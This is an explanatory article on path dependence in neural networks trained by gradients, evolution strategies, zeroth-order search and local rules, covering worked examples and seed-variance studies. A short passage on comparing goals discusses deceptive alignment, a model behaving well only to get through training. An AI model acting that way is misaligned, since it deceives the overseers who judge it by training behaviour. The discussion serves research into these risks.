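# Path dependence in neural networks trained by evolution, zeroth-order search and local learning rules

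## How the learners differ: gradients, populations, perturbations and local signals

Path dependence is the extent to which a trained neural network depends on details of its training, such as the starting weights, the order of the data or an intervention early in the run, as well as on the task and the architecture. Two networks of the same design can learn the same data to the same accuracy and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have studied path dependence mostly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method in deep learning. It is much less clear whether their findings hold for evolutionary search, for methods that estimate slopes from trial perturbations, or for the local learning rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain.

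Some of these alternatives are in practical use in 2026. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used an evolutionary method to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights that had already been pretrained with gradients. Local rules appear mostly in small networks and in experimental hardware, such as the memristor circuits in *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025). The largest networks still rely on gradients or closely related methods, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), Al Mubasher and Awad's survey of architectures and training methods.

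### Loss, gradient and the SGD step

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write θ for the whole list. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and training means changing θ so that the loss falls. One step of SGD takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the slope with respect to each weight) and moves every weight a short distance downhill:

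θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; batch)

The number η is the learning rate. The randomness in training comes from the starting weights and the order of the batches. The computer generates both from a number called the seed, so they change only when the seed does.

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes this gradient. Take a network with an input x, two hidden layers with activities h₁ and h₂, and three weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. Each hidden layer forms a weighted sum of what comes in (a₁ = W₁x, then a₂ = W₂h₁) and passes it through a nonlinear function f, so that h₁ = f(a₁) and h₂ = f(a₂). Let e be the error at the output, that is, output minus target. Backpropagation gives each hidden layer its own error signal:

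δ₂ = (W₃ᵀ e) ⊙ f′(a₂)

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀ δ₂) ⊙ f′(a₁)

Here ᵀ transposes a matrix, so that it carries signals backwards, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each weight matrix changes in proportion to its layer's error signal and incoming activity: ΔW₁ = −η δ₁xᵀ, ΔW₂ = −η δ₂h₁ᵀ and ΔW₃ = −η eh₂ᵀ. The error must travel back through the same weights that carried the activity forward, a requirement that most local rules drop.

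Backpropagation computes the exact gradient only for the current batch, and gradients vary between batches, so SGD is itself a noisy method. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured this variation in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a network of about 3.3 million weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the gradients from two random batches of 50 images had an average correlation of 39%.

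### Evolution strategies: one centre, many perturbations

An evolution strategy (ES) computes no derivatives at all. It keeps one current set of weights, the centre θ. In each iteration it draws N lists of Gaussian noise, ε₁ to ε_N, each as long as θ, and builds N perturbed copies of the network with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. It runs every copy on the task and records a reward Rᵢ. It then standardises the rewards, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives each copy a score zᵢ that is positive if the copy did better than average and negative if it did worse. The centre moves by the score-weighted average of the noise:

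θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

with α as the step size. The algorithm discards the copies and starts again from the new centre. Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for all the models they trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

The update tends to increase reward because noise that raises a copy's score enters the average with a positive weight, while noise that has no bearing on the reward enters with a random sign and partly cancels. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng et al., 2026) states this formally. Without standardisation, the average (1/Nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ equals, in expectation, the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is the mean reward over the distribution of copies around θ. A centre on a narrow peak scores badly on this objective because most of the copies around it land outside the peak, where reward is lower.

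The earliest versions of ES compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better, but the modern form can improve without finding a better offspring. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and found that, for most of the run, all the perturbed copies scored below the centre, yet the centre kept improving. Their explanation is that in a space of billions of dimensions all Gaussian perturbations have almost the same length, so leaving the centre lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the differences between copies still carry information about the slope. Smaller perturbations produced some copies better than the centre, but training went worse because fine-grained irregularities in the reward obscured the useful differences.

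The same work splits the ES step into movement along the gradient and movement at right angles to it. In the simplest case, where reward changes linearly with the weights, the expected movement along the gradient is α whatever the population size N. The movement at right angles is about α√((d − 1)/N) for a model with d weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, ES moves roughly 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful progress, so much of its path resembles a random walk.

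### Zeroth-order methods and their identity with paired ES

Zeroth-order methods estimate the slope from loss values alone. The classical two-point estimator draws one random direction ε, evaluates the loss a small step forwards and a small step backwards along it, and multiplies the difference by the direction:

ĝ = [L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)] / 2σ · ε

The fraction is the slope along ε. As σ shrinks, the estimate ĝ approaches εεᵀ∇L, which is the part of the gradient that lies along ε, scaled up. An optimiser can use ĝ in place of the backpropagated gradient.

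The best-known language-model example is MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. Its main contribution was to save memory. Instead of storing the noise ε, which has one entry for every weight, MeZO stores the seed that generated it and regenerates ε when needed. Training then takes no more memory than running the model. With a 13-billion-weight model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It used about a twelfth of the memory but needed 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625. It worked only when the task was phrased as a prompt similar to the text used in pretraining. Malladi and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a loss surface that curves in relatively few directions, and that MeZO's speed depends more on the number of those directions than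 on the number of weights. *AdaMeZO* (2026) adds the step-size adaptation of Adam, a common refinement of SGD, without the extra memory Adam usually needs.

ES and the two-point estimator look like separate inventions, but a few lines of algebra join them. Suppose ES draws its perturbations in opposite pairs, +ε and −ε, a practice called antithetic sampling. The contribution of one pair to the unstandardised ES average is

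(1/2σ) [R(θ + σε) · ε + R(θ − σε) · (−ε)] = [R(θ + σε) − R(θ − σε)] / 2σ · ε

If the reward is the negative of the loss, the antithetic ES estimate is the two-point estimate with its sign reversed, and climbing the reward is the same as descending the loss. Ba and colleagues state that antithetic ES and two-point zeroth-order estimation are algebraically identical when they use the same objective and perturbations. Standardising the rewards changes only the step length, because the mean cancels within each pair. A finding about the path of one method is therefore often evidence about the path of the other.

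In practice the match is looser, partly because current ES work on language models mostly uses unpaired perturbations. When Ba and colleagues compared paired and unpaired perturbations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pairing brought no benefit, apparently because the two copies of the model soon generate different text and their rewards stop varying together. The number of perturbations also matters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that when a small language model was trained from scratch with ES, a population of two, the analogue of MeZO, did much worse than large populations on the same data. Results should transfer best between versions with the same population size and kind of reward.

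### Genetic algorithms and population-based training: many lineages

Both methods described so far follow a single point through weight space. Zhang and colleagues call the perturbed copies in ES "pseudo-offspring" because the algorithm combines them all into one centre and none has descendants of its own.

A genetic algorithm does give its networks descendants. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a deliberately simple version to train game-playing networks with more than 4 million weights. In each generation, the algorithm scored a population of 1,000 networks and kept the top few as parents. It created all but one of the next generation's networks by picking a parent at random for each and adding Gaussian noise to that parent's weights (θ′ = θ + σε). The remaining network was an unchanged copy of the best one. The algorithm did not average or mix parents. On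 13 Atari games, it performed about as well overall as ES and two gradient-based methods of the time.

Such and colleagues stored each of these networks as a record of its lineage, made up of its first ancestor's starting seed and the seeds of all the mutations since. This list is enough to rebuild the network exactly, and it compressed the final networks at least 8,000-fold. A MeZO run can be compressed in a similar way, into one seed and one number per step, but that record describes a single unbranched path, whereas the genetic algorithm's records form a tree in which most branches die out.

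Population-based training, described in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), combines lineages with gradients. Each member of the population trains by ordinary gradient steps under its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). At intervals, weaker members copy the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger member, and the algorithm then randomly changes the copied hyperparameters. A member's weights therefore follow the gradient until it copies another member, when they jump to new values. How a learner finds its direction is separate from how many lineages it keeps, and either could affect path dependence.

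Dailey and colleagues tested a variant of ES that helps to separate the effects of selection and averaging. They took only the best of 30 perturbations, shrank it to the size of a normal ES step and moved the centre along it. The model still improved, but clearly less than with the full weighted average. Selection alone can therefore find a useful direction, but much of the strength of ES comes from averaging.

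### Local learning rules

A local learning rule changes each connection using signals available at that connection. The oldest form is Hebbian: a connection strengthens when the units at its two ends are active together. For an input xᵢ, an output y and the weight wᵢ between them,

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ y

Repeated without restraint, this makes weights grow indefinitely. Oja's rule adds a term that shrinks them as the output grows:

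Δwᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

A single linear unit trained with Oja's rule settles on the direction in which its inputs vary most. The rule has no error term, so it isn't directly tied to a task. Researchers therefore often combine it with an error-driven rule, as in *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024), which reports that the combination improves learning even when the error arrives through imperfect feedback.

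Feedback alignment keeps the error and gives up the exact return path. It replaces the transposed weights of backpropagation with fixed random matrices B₁ and B₂:

δ₂ = (B₂ e) ⊙ f′(a₂)

δ₁ = (B₁ δ₂) ⊙ f′(a₁)

Direct feedback alignment (DFA), which Nøkland (2016) proposed in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sends the output error straight to every layer:

δ₂ = (B₂ e) ⊙ f′(a₂)

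δ₁ = (B₁ e) ⊙ f′(a₁)

The weight changes then follow from δ₁ and δ₂ just as in backpropagation. In both rules the last matrix, W₃, receives its true gradient.

Random feedback can train a network for two reasons. Any step less than 90 degrees from the steepest downhill direction still goes downhill if it is short enough, and the forward weights adapt to the feedback. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) trained a small linear network and tracked the angle between the feedback alignment and backpropagation signals. The angle began near 90 degrees, which means no agreement, and soon narrowed, though it never reached zero. They traced the cause by training the layers in turn. The random matrix first changes the lower weights, which shape the hidden activity. That activity then shapes the upper weights,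 which come to resemble the transpose of the random matrix. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment ended with 2.1% error, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

An experiment by Nøkland shows that direct feedback alignment (DFA) can start in a different direction from backpropagation and still recover. He froze the first layer of a network at random values and trained the rest by backpropagation to about 5% training error. He then unfroze the first layer and continued training with either backpropagation or DFA. With backpropagation, the error fell steadily to zero. With DFA, it first rose, then fell to zero in a similar number of passes through the data. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021) note in *Align, then memorise* that DFA trains Transformers, the architecture behind language models, but is known to fail on convolutional networks. They also show that DFA's feedback matrices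 influence which of several equally good solutions a network reaches.

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) presented e-prop in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*. It trains networks whose units communicate in brief pulses. Each connection keeps a fading trace of its recent activity, and the rule multiplies that trace by an error signal from outside the connection.

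In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer. The network adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors, and each weight changes according to its local error.

Equilibrium propagation lets a network settle twice, once freely and once with its output nudged slightly towards the target. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the weight change as a Hebbian step at the nudged state plus a reversed Hebbian step at the free state.

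Forward-forward replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that a local measure of "goodness" is high for real data and low for false data.

### Ordering the rules by closeness to the gradient

The usual way to compare a learning rule with backpropagation is to compute both updates at the same weights and measure the angle between them, or its cosine, as *Contrastive learning in tunable dynamical systems* (2026) does for physical systems that learn. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* notes that two unrelated directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so even a modest departure from 90 degrees can be meaningful.

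Updates can scatter around the gradient direction or lean consistently towards a wrong one, and the angle between a single step and the gradient combines both errors. ES is the extreme case of scatter. In the MNIST experiment of Zhang and colleagues, ES with 10,000 perturbations had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient, a tenth of that between two SGD batches. This is reasonably close to the 5.5% or so that the formula of Dailey and colleagues gives for a network of that size. The ES runs still reached 96.99% accuracy, against 98.69% for SGD in the same number of steps. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to SGD until its correlation matched that of ES, the two learning curves nearly coincided, including small fluctuations caused by the batches. They used a small σ, however, and the match between ES and noisy SGD is less certain for language models, where the perturbations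 are large enough for curvature to matter.

The error in feedback alignment's updates is mainly bias. Each update may be far closer to the gradient than an ES update is, but averaging doesn't remove the bias, which comes from the random feedback matrices. This is likely to matter for path dependence, because runs that share feedback matrices also share the bias, whereas the noise in ES updates changes with every seed. The table below therefore ranks the rules by how close their average update direction is to the gradient, closest first.

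| Learner | What drives the update | Relation to the gradient of the task loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with backpropagation | Error carried back through the network's own weights | Exact for each batch |
| Equilibrium propagation | Difference between a free and a nudged state | Exact in the limit of a very weak nudge |
| Two-point zeroth-order methods and ES | Loss or reward at perturbed weights | Correct on average for a slightly smoothed loss; very noisy in any one step |
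| E-prop | Local activity trace times an error signal | Approximate |
| Feedback alignment and DFA | Error carried through fixed random matrices | Consistently off, but usually downhill once the weights align |
| Predictive coding | Mismatch between neighbouring layers | Close under some conditions, distant under others |
| Genetic algorithm | Survival of the better-scoring mutants | No estimate; survivors tend to lie uphill in reward |
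| Forward-forward | Each layer's own goodness measure | Follows a different, local objective |
| Hebbian and Oja's rules | Joint activity of connected units | None, unless combined with an error signal |

Population-based training has no row because its members usually take ordinary gradient steps. The entries in the lower half of the table are based more on the form of the rules than on measurement. For equilibrium propagation, *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) shows theoretically that the gap from the true gradient shrinks in proportion to the strength of the nudge, or to its square if the network settles under both a positive and a negative nudge. Among perturbation methods, *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) finds that perturbing the activities of units gives a less noisy gradient estimate than perturbing the weights.

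One recent comparison suggests that the ordering shows up in what networks learn. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) measured how closely the internal activity of image-classifying networks resembles activity in the first visual area of the brain. Before training, the correlation was about 0.09 to 0.10 for every network. Training reduced it to about 0.02 under both backpropagation and feedback alignment, but only to about 0.06 under predictive coding and a Hebbian rule based on the timing of pulses. Feedback alignment therefore gave about the same result as backpropagation even though it sends errors back through random weights, while predictive coding was closer to the Hebbian rule even though it can approximate backpropagation in other set-ups.

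## What path dependence means, and what it can be measured on

Whether two runs of a learner end in the same place depends on how closely the learner follows the gradient and on what counts as the same place. A widely discussed definition of path dependence, from AI alignment research, focuses on behaviour. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as how strongly a model's behaviour responds to the details and dynamics of its training. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about whether current training has a lot of path dependence or a little.

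If path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly change how the finished model generalises to inputs unlike its training data. A feature that the network learns early can fill a role that another feature would have filled later, so the order of learning matters. Inspecting the network halfway through training then gives a good idea of the final model, and an early correction is likely to last. But two laboratories with nearly the same recipe may get different models. If path dependence is low, they can expect similar models, and a general bias in training, such as one towards simple solutions, may be enough to predict the result. But a halfway inspection is much less useful, because later training may remove whatever it found.

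Hebbar and Hubinger suggest reasons why training history might or might not affect the outcome. History could matter because an early feature may remove so much of the error that little gradient remains to build a rival, or because a computation with many sequential steps is hard to build if none of its parts is useful alone. But a network with very many weights may have low-loss paths between solutions that look quite different, and training may replace clumsy early circuits (groups of units that carry out one part of a computation) with better ones, which would make history matter less. In one of their diagrams, features C and D exclude each other, and which one appears depends on what the network learned first. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that early training decides the outcome, but if training continues and a new feature E replaces both C and D, every run ends alike.

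### What the outcome may depend on

Different starting weights can make runs differ from the first step onward. Runs that fine-tune the same pretrained model share their starting weights, which removes this source of difference. Direct feedback alignment (DFA) also sets its fixed feedback matrices at random before training. Training adds further randomness, and its source depends on the learning method.

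| Learner | Chance at the start | Chance during the run |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Starting weights | Order of the data |
| ES and two-point methods | Starting weights of the one centre | Perturbations; also the data order if each step scores only some examples |
| Genetic algorithm | Starting weights of every founder | Choice of parents, mutations, luck in scoring |
| Feedback alignment and DFA | Starting weights and feedback matrices | Order of the data |
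| Hebbian and Oja's rules | Starting weights | Order of the data |

In SGD, data order and optimiser noise are nearly the same, because all the noise comes from the batches. ES lets an experimenter separate them by fixing the data and changing only the seed for the perturbations. For gradient training, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, repeated runs with different seeds and computed a range of metrics throughout each one. They wanted to see how data order and starting weights affect a model's internals, and so make some runs converge faster or perform better than others.

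Large noise can also make little difference to where training ends up. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues compared batch sizes on image and language data and found that, when a network sees each example only once, the extra noise of small batches does not lead to better solutions. In that setting, their only benefit is to reduce the computation needed for training. The researchers suggest that SGD here takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow. If so, data order should be a weak source of path dependence in single-pass training, but this is an inference, because the study compared batch sizes rather than repeated runs.

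Developers can also change a run on purpose. Hebbar and Hubinger's examples of early interventions are a small amount of adversarial training (training on inputs designed to make the model fail), a few special training examples, and some human feedback added to reinforcement learning. Unlike a change of seed, these interventions are meant to push the model in a particular direction, and that difference matters for how path dependence is defined.

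### When the model shapes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour affects what it sees next, whereas in most language model pretraining the text is the same whatever the model does. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this feedback loop to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. The commenter added that language models that write out their reasoning could create a similar loop if they learn from what they wrote.

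A simple urn model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model can answer questions in two equally correct styles, and its training set starts with one answer in each. At every step the model picks a style with probability equal to that style's share of the set, and its answer joins the set. The first new answer moves the shares from one half each to two thirds and one third, but after 1,000 steps, one more answer moves them by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares settle in every run, but at a value that differs between runs and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the new answers came from a fixed source that used both styles equally, the shares would approach one half in every run.

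This loop doesn't depend on gradients. ES, a genetic algorithm or a local rule with a broadcast reward could all produce it if the model's past answers entered its training set or its behaviour decided which tasks came next. But when an ES run scores its copies on a fixed list of puzzles, the expected reward for a given set of weights is the same however the run reached them, so the past can affect the run only through the current weights and the optimiser's settings.

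### Levels of agreement between two runs

Comparing weights is the strictest test, but often the least informative. If two units in a hidden layer swap places along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the output stays the same for every input. Oja's rule is an even simpler example. The weights of its single unit can end up pointing either way along the direction of greatest variation, and with small learning steps the starting weights determine which.

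In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton trained networks on the same task along two different paths. On one path, which they call steady learning, performance on the training and test data improved together. The other path was grokking, in which a network does well on test data only after a long period of overtraining. They compared the paths on three tasks: handwritten digits, modular addition (in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face) and classifying the phases of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Networks on both paths learned the same internal features, which are the patterns a network picks out of its input. On the Ising task, they learned to calculate the energy of each snapshot of the magnet. However, networks trained on one path could encode these features up to ten times more efficiently than those trained on the other. On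 these three simple tasks, then, the path affected how the networks encoded features but not which features they learned.

The same experiments show why the length of training matters in such comparisons. The time a network took to grok followed a power law in the strength of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, over more than four orders of magnitude. Comparing test scores before the slower network had grokked would show a much larger difference between the two paths than comparing them afterwards.

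There is also weak evidence that different language models develop similar features. Induction heads are components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, pointed out in a comment on the post by Hebbar and Hubinger that these heads form suddenly and at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. He saw this as evidence against path dependence, though he had also found that the timing is very sensitive to how the model encodes word positions.

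Test scores are easy to compare, but two networks that each answer 90% of questions correctly may make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on a fifth of the questions. Networks that agree on the test questions may still differ on unfamiliar inputs. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger gives an example from Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, in which a network learns to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another and then meets the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but Hubinger reports that networks consistently sort by colour. A task can therefore have more than one solution without making the outcome path-dependent, since all the runs may settle on the same one.

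Goals are the hardest level to compare, because researchers have to infer them from behaviour and can tell two goals apart only when they lead to different actions. A model that behaves well only to get through training could match a well-intentioned one on every training example. Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment is based on this possibility.

One commenter on the 2022 post guessed that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours. The results on grokking only partly fit this guess, because they show agreement on features where the commenter would have expected some divergence.

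### A rare outcome that a nudge can reach

In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one person was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another disagreed, citing a two-layer network, 500 units wide, that learns a boundary between classes of points. The network learns a different boundary when trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero. When the penalty was applied for only about the first 100 steps, its effect on the boundary lasted for at least 5,000 more.

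The second commenter argued that replication proves less than it seems to. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same end state, no feasible number of repeated runs would find the exception. But 10¹⁵ is about 2⁵⁰, so reaching the exception takes only about 50 bits of selection, which a simple intervention such as the brief penalty can easily supply. The first commenter accepted this but still declined to call it path dependence, arguing that the path makes no difference across the runs that training would ordinarily produce.

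The two readings are consistent about how training behaves but differ on which changes should count as path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger's definition is broad enough to cover both, but their longer list of properties separates variance across runs from sensitivity to early interventions. Repeating a run with new seeds measures only the variance. A developer who wants to know whether an early correction will last, or whether an attacker could redirect a run, has to try the intervention.

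Learners other than SGD could have either of the two properties without the other. ES runs might vary a lot between seeds because their perturbations are so noisy, and the same noise might erase all trace of a small early nudge. Seed studies alone would then make ES look easier to steer than it is.

### An outcome that depends on the data but not on their order

David Johnston raised a different difficulty in a comment on Hubinger's talk. Hubinger had analysed a world of high path dependence by asking which change to the model would improve performance most at each stage. Johnston read this as assuming that every step lowers the loss over all the training data, and that training never moves between states with equal loss. Under those assumptions, the model goes through the same sequence of updates regardless of which part of the data each step uses. Reordering the data would therefore not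 change the resulting model, though training on different data could produce a very different one. Johnston doubted that this counted as path dependence.

It seems best to count the training set as part of the task, so that a change in the model caused by different data counts as learning rather than path dependence. Data order is then a source of path dependence only if the same examples in a new sequence give a different result. In a comment on the same talk, TurnTrout gave an example of a difference that comes from the data. Image classifiers often rely on texture more than on shape, and TurnTrout attributed this to training them on small random crops, which preserve an object's texture but seldom its outline. With larger crops, he wrote, networks reliably learn shape. Two laboratories that crop their images differently would therefore get different models, even if the runs within each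 laboratory all agreed and so showed no path dependence in this narrower sense.

Gradient descent on the full training set has no data order, and neither does ES when it scores every copy on every example. Both can still reach different solutions from different starting weights, so removing data order doesn't remove all dependence on history.

### A worked example with two wells

Take a network with a single weight x that it applies twice, so that an input u produces the output x²u. The network should learn to return its input unchanged. For u = 1 the loss is

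L(x) = (x² − 1)²

which is zero at x = −1 and x = +1 and rises to 1 at x = 0. The slope is 4x(x² − 1), so gradient descent with small steps takes every positive start to +1 and every negative start to −1. If the starts come from a bell curve centred on zero, half the runs end in each well. A nudge that moves a trained network from −1 by less than one unit fades away, while a larger one, up to the far side of the other well, sends it to +1 for good.

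The starting point alone determines the final weights, but it doesn't affect the network's behaviour, because x²u equals u in both wells. If the network also had a second output, xu, that training never scored, the two groups of runs would have the same loss but produce opposite values for that output.

The two-point zeroth-order method behaves like gradient descent here if its perturbations and steps are small. Its estimate is then the true slope multiplied by ε², which is never negative, so each run descends into the nearer well. ES with large perturbations is different, because it descends the loss averaged over the noise. For Gaussian noise ε of scale σ, the average of (x + ε)² is x² + σ², and the average of (x + ε)⁴ is x⁴ + 6σ²x² + 3σ⁴. Expanding L(x) as x⁴ − 2x² + 1 and substituting gives

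L_σ(x) = x⁴ + (6σ² − 2)x² + constant

When σ is below 1/√3, about 0.577, this curve has two minima, at ±√(1 − 3σ²), with a ridge of height (1 − 3σ²)² between them. At σ = 0.5, the minima have moved in to ±0.5 and the ridge is only 1/16 high. Above that threshold, the curve has a single minimum at zero.

Every starting weight now leads to zero, which is a poor solution because the original loss there is 1. If σ then shrinks, the two wells reappear on either side of zero, and the random perturbations around that time determine which one the weight enters. The outcome therefore no longer depends on the starting weight.

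A small change to the task gives a better result. Add a tilt of 0.3x to the loss. The wells now lie near −1.04, where the loss is about −0.31, and near +0.96, where it is about 0.29. Gradient descent from any start above roughly 0.075 still ends in the worse one. Because the noise averages to zero, smoothing leaves the tilt unchanged, and at σ = 0.6 the slope of the smoothed loss is

4x³ + 0.32x + 0.3

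This is zero only near x = −0.36, so ES goes there from either side. As σ shrinks, the minimum moves left towards −1.04, and the centre follows it if σ shrinks slowly enough. The right-hand well reappears only when σ falls below about 0.47, and by then the centre is near −0.67, far to the left of that well. A genetic algorithm can also find the deeper well. If its population has members at the bottom of both wells, selection discards the ones on the right.

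Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish how well a model partway through training predicts the final model from how well one run predicts another. They note that a single scale of path dependence assumes one is high when the other is low, but they leave open whether this holds. In the two-well example, plain gradient descent fits the assumption, because the early position predicts the final well but separate runs disagree. ES on the tilted loss also fits, because a run that starts on the right ends on the left and all the runs agree. But with gradient descent from a shared pretrained weight near +1, both predictions are good. With ES on the untilted loss and a shrinking σ, both are poor, and every run sits at zero partway through, so its position there doesn't predict where it will end. The two therefore need to be measured separately.

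None of this shows how ES behaves in a large network. Smoothing merges two wells only if σ is comparable with the distance between them, and Qiu and colleagues used a σ of 0.001 on each weight of their language models. Experiments would have to show whether those models have separate wells that close together.

### Path dependence of what, for which learner

In the example, the answer depended on σ, which belongs to the learner, on the tilt, which belongs to the task, and on whether we compared x or x²u. It therefore makes little sense to ask how path-dependent neural networks are in general. Robert Kirk made a similar point in a comment on the post, where he suggested asking about particular training processes instead of machine learning as a whole. He added that developers could then choose a process partly for its path dependence. Hubinger agreed and called this an important point at which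 to intervene. In the post, he and Hebbar had proposed that a "general factor" of path dependence probably runs across tasks and architectures. That remains a hypothesis, and in the grokking results, features and encodings already differ in path dependence within a single task.

Kirk also noted that path dependence is easier to establish than its absence. If two runs behave differently on even a single input, some detail of training mattered. To show that no detail mattered, a researcher would have to show that the models are equivalent on practically every input, and since their weights will almost never match, the models have to be compared at a more abstract level. The strength of a report that two runs agree therefore depends on the range of inputs tested.

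## Run-to-run variability: do repeated runs give the same model?

The most direct way to look for path dependence is to train the same network again with a different seed and compare the two models. Run-to-run variability is the spread of a measured quantity across such repeats. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation after a ± sign. This spread doesn't show how the learner would respond to a deliberate intervention.

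### Training noise and evaluation noise

Two different scores don't always mean two different models. Let a be a model's accuracy over every input the task could supply. An experimenter sees only a score s = a + e, where e is an error that comes from testing on a limited set of questions or from sampling the model's answers at random. If the two parts are independent, their variances across runs add up:

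Var(s) = Var(a) + Var(e)

Var(a) is training noise, which is evidence of path dependence, and Var(e) is evaluation noise. Giving every run the same test questions doesn't remove evaluation noise, because two equally accurate models may fail on different questions, and the test may happen to include more of the questions that one of them fails.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated real differences between runs from noise caused by the finite test set. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early pretrained language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Jordan estimated that it would be 0.21 and 2.08 over the whole distribution of inputs. Subtracting the variances leaves roughly 0.8 points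 of test-set noise for each model. This noise accounts for nearly all the variation in the smaller model's scores but little of the variation in the larger model's. Picking the 15% of the smaller model's runs that did best on validation data improved test performance by only 0.09 points.

Researchers who report one run per method can easily mistake training noise for an effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared data sets and training recipes. They then ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every data and recipe effect they had measured. Random sampling of answers could not explain the differences, because the models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They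 calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

Most of the studies below used three to five runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the value estimated from three runs.

### Gradient training: similar scores, sometimes very different behaviour

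Networks trained with gradients usually get similar scores on ordinary tests across repeated runs. Picard (2021) found a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 0.5 points between the best and worst runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. With some exceptions, these runs were also stable in their performance on other tasks, their internal representations and the course of their training.

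Longer training doesn't necessarily bring runs closer together. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers for 50 to 2,000 passes through the data. Accuracy differed by up to about 2 points between these settings, but the variance between runs stayed much the same. The runs' internal representations differed slightly more after longer training.

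Repeated runs can score alike on one test and very differently on another. The best-known example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

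*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better models as using syntax and the failing ones as using something close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. Both strategies get almost the same score on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that a network with few built-in biases can reach equally easily, and that making runs more consistent may require stronger biases.

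Robustness can vary even more than this. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they ran a program that tries to prove that no pixel change smaller than ε can alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of images with such a proof. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

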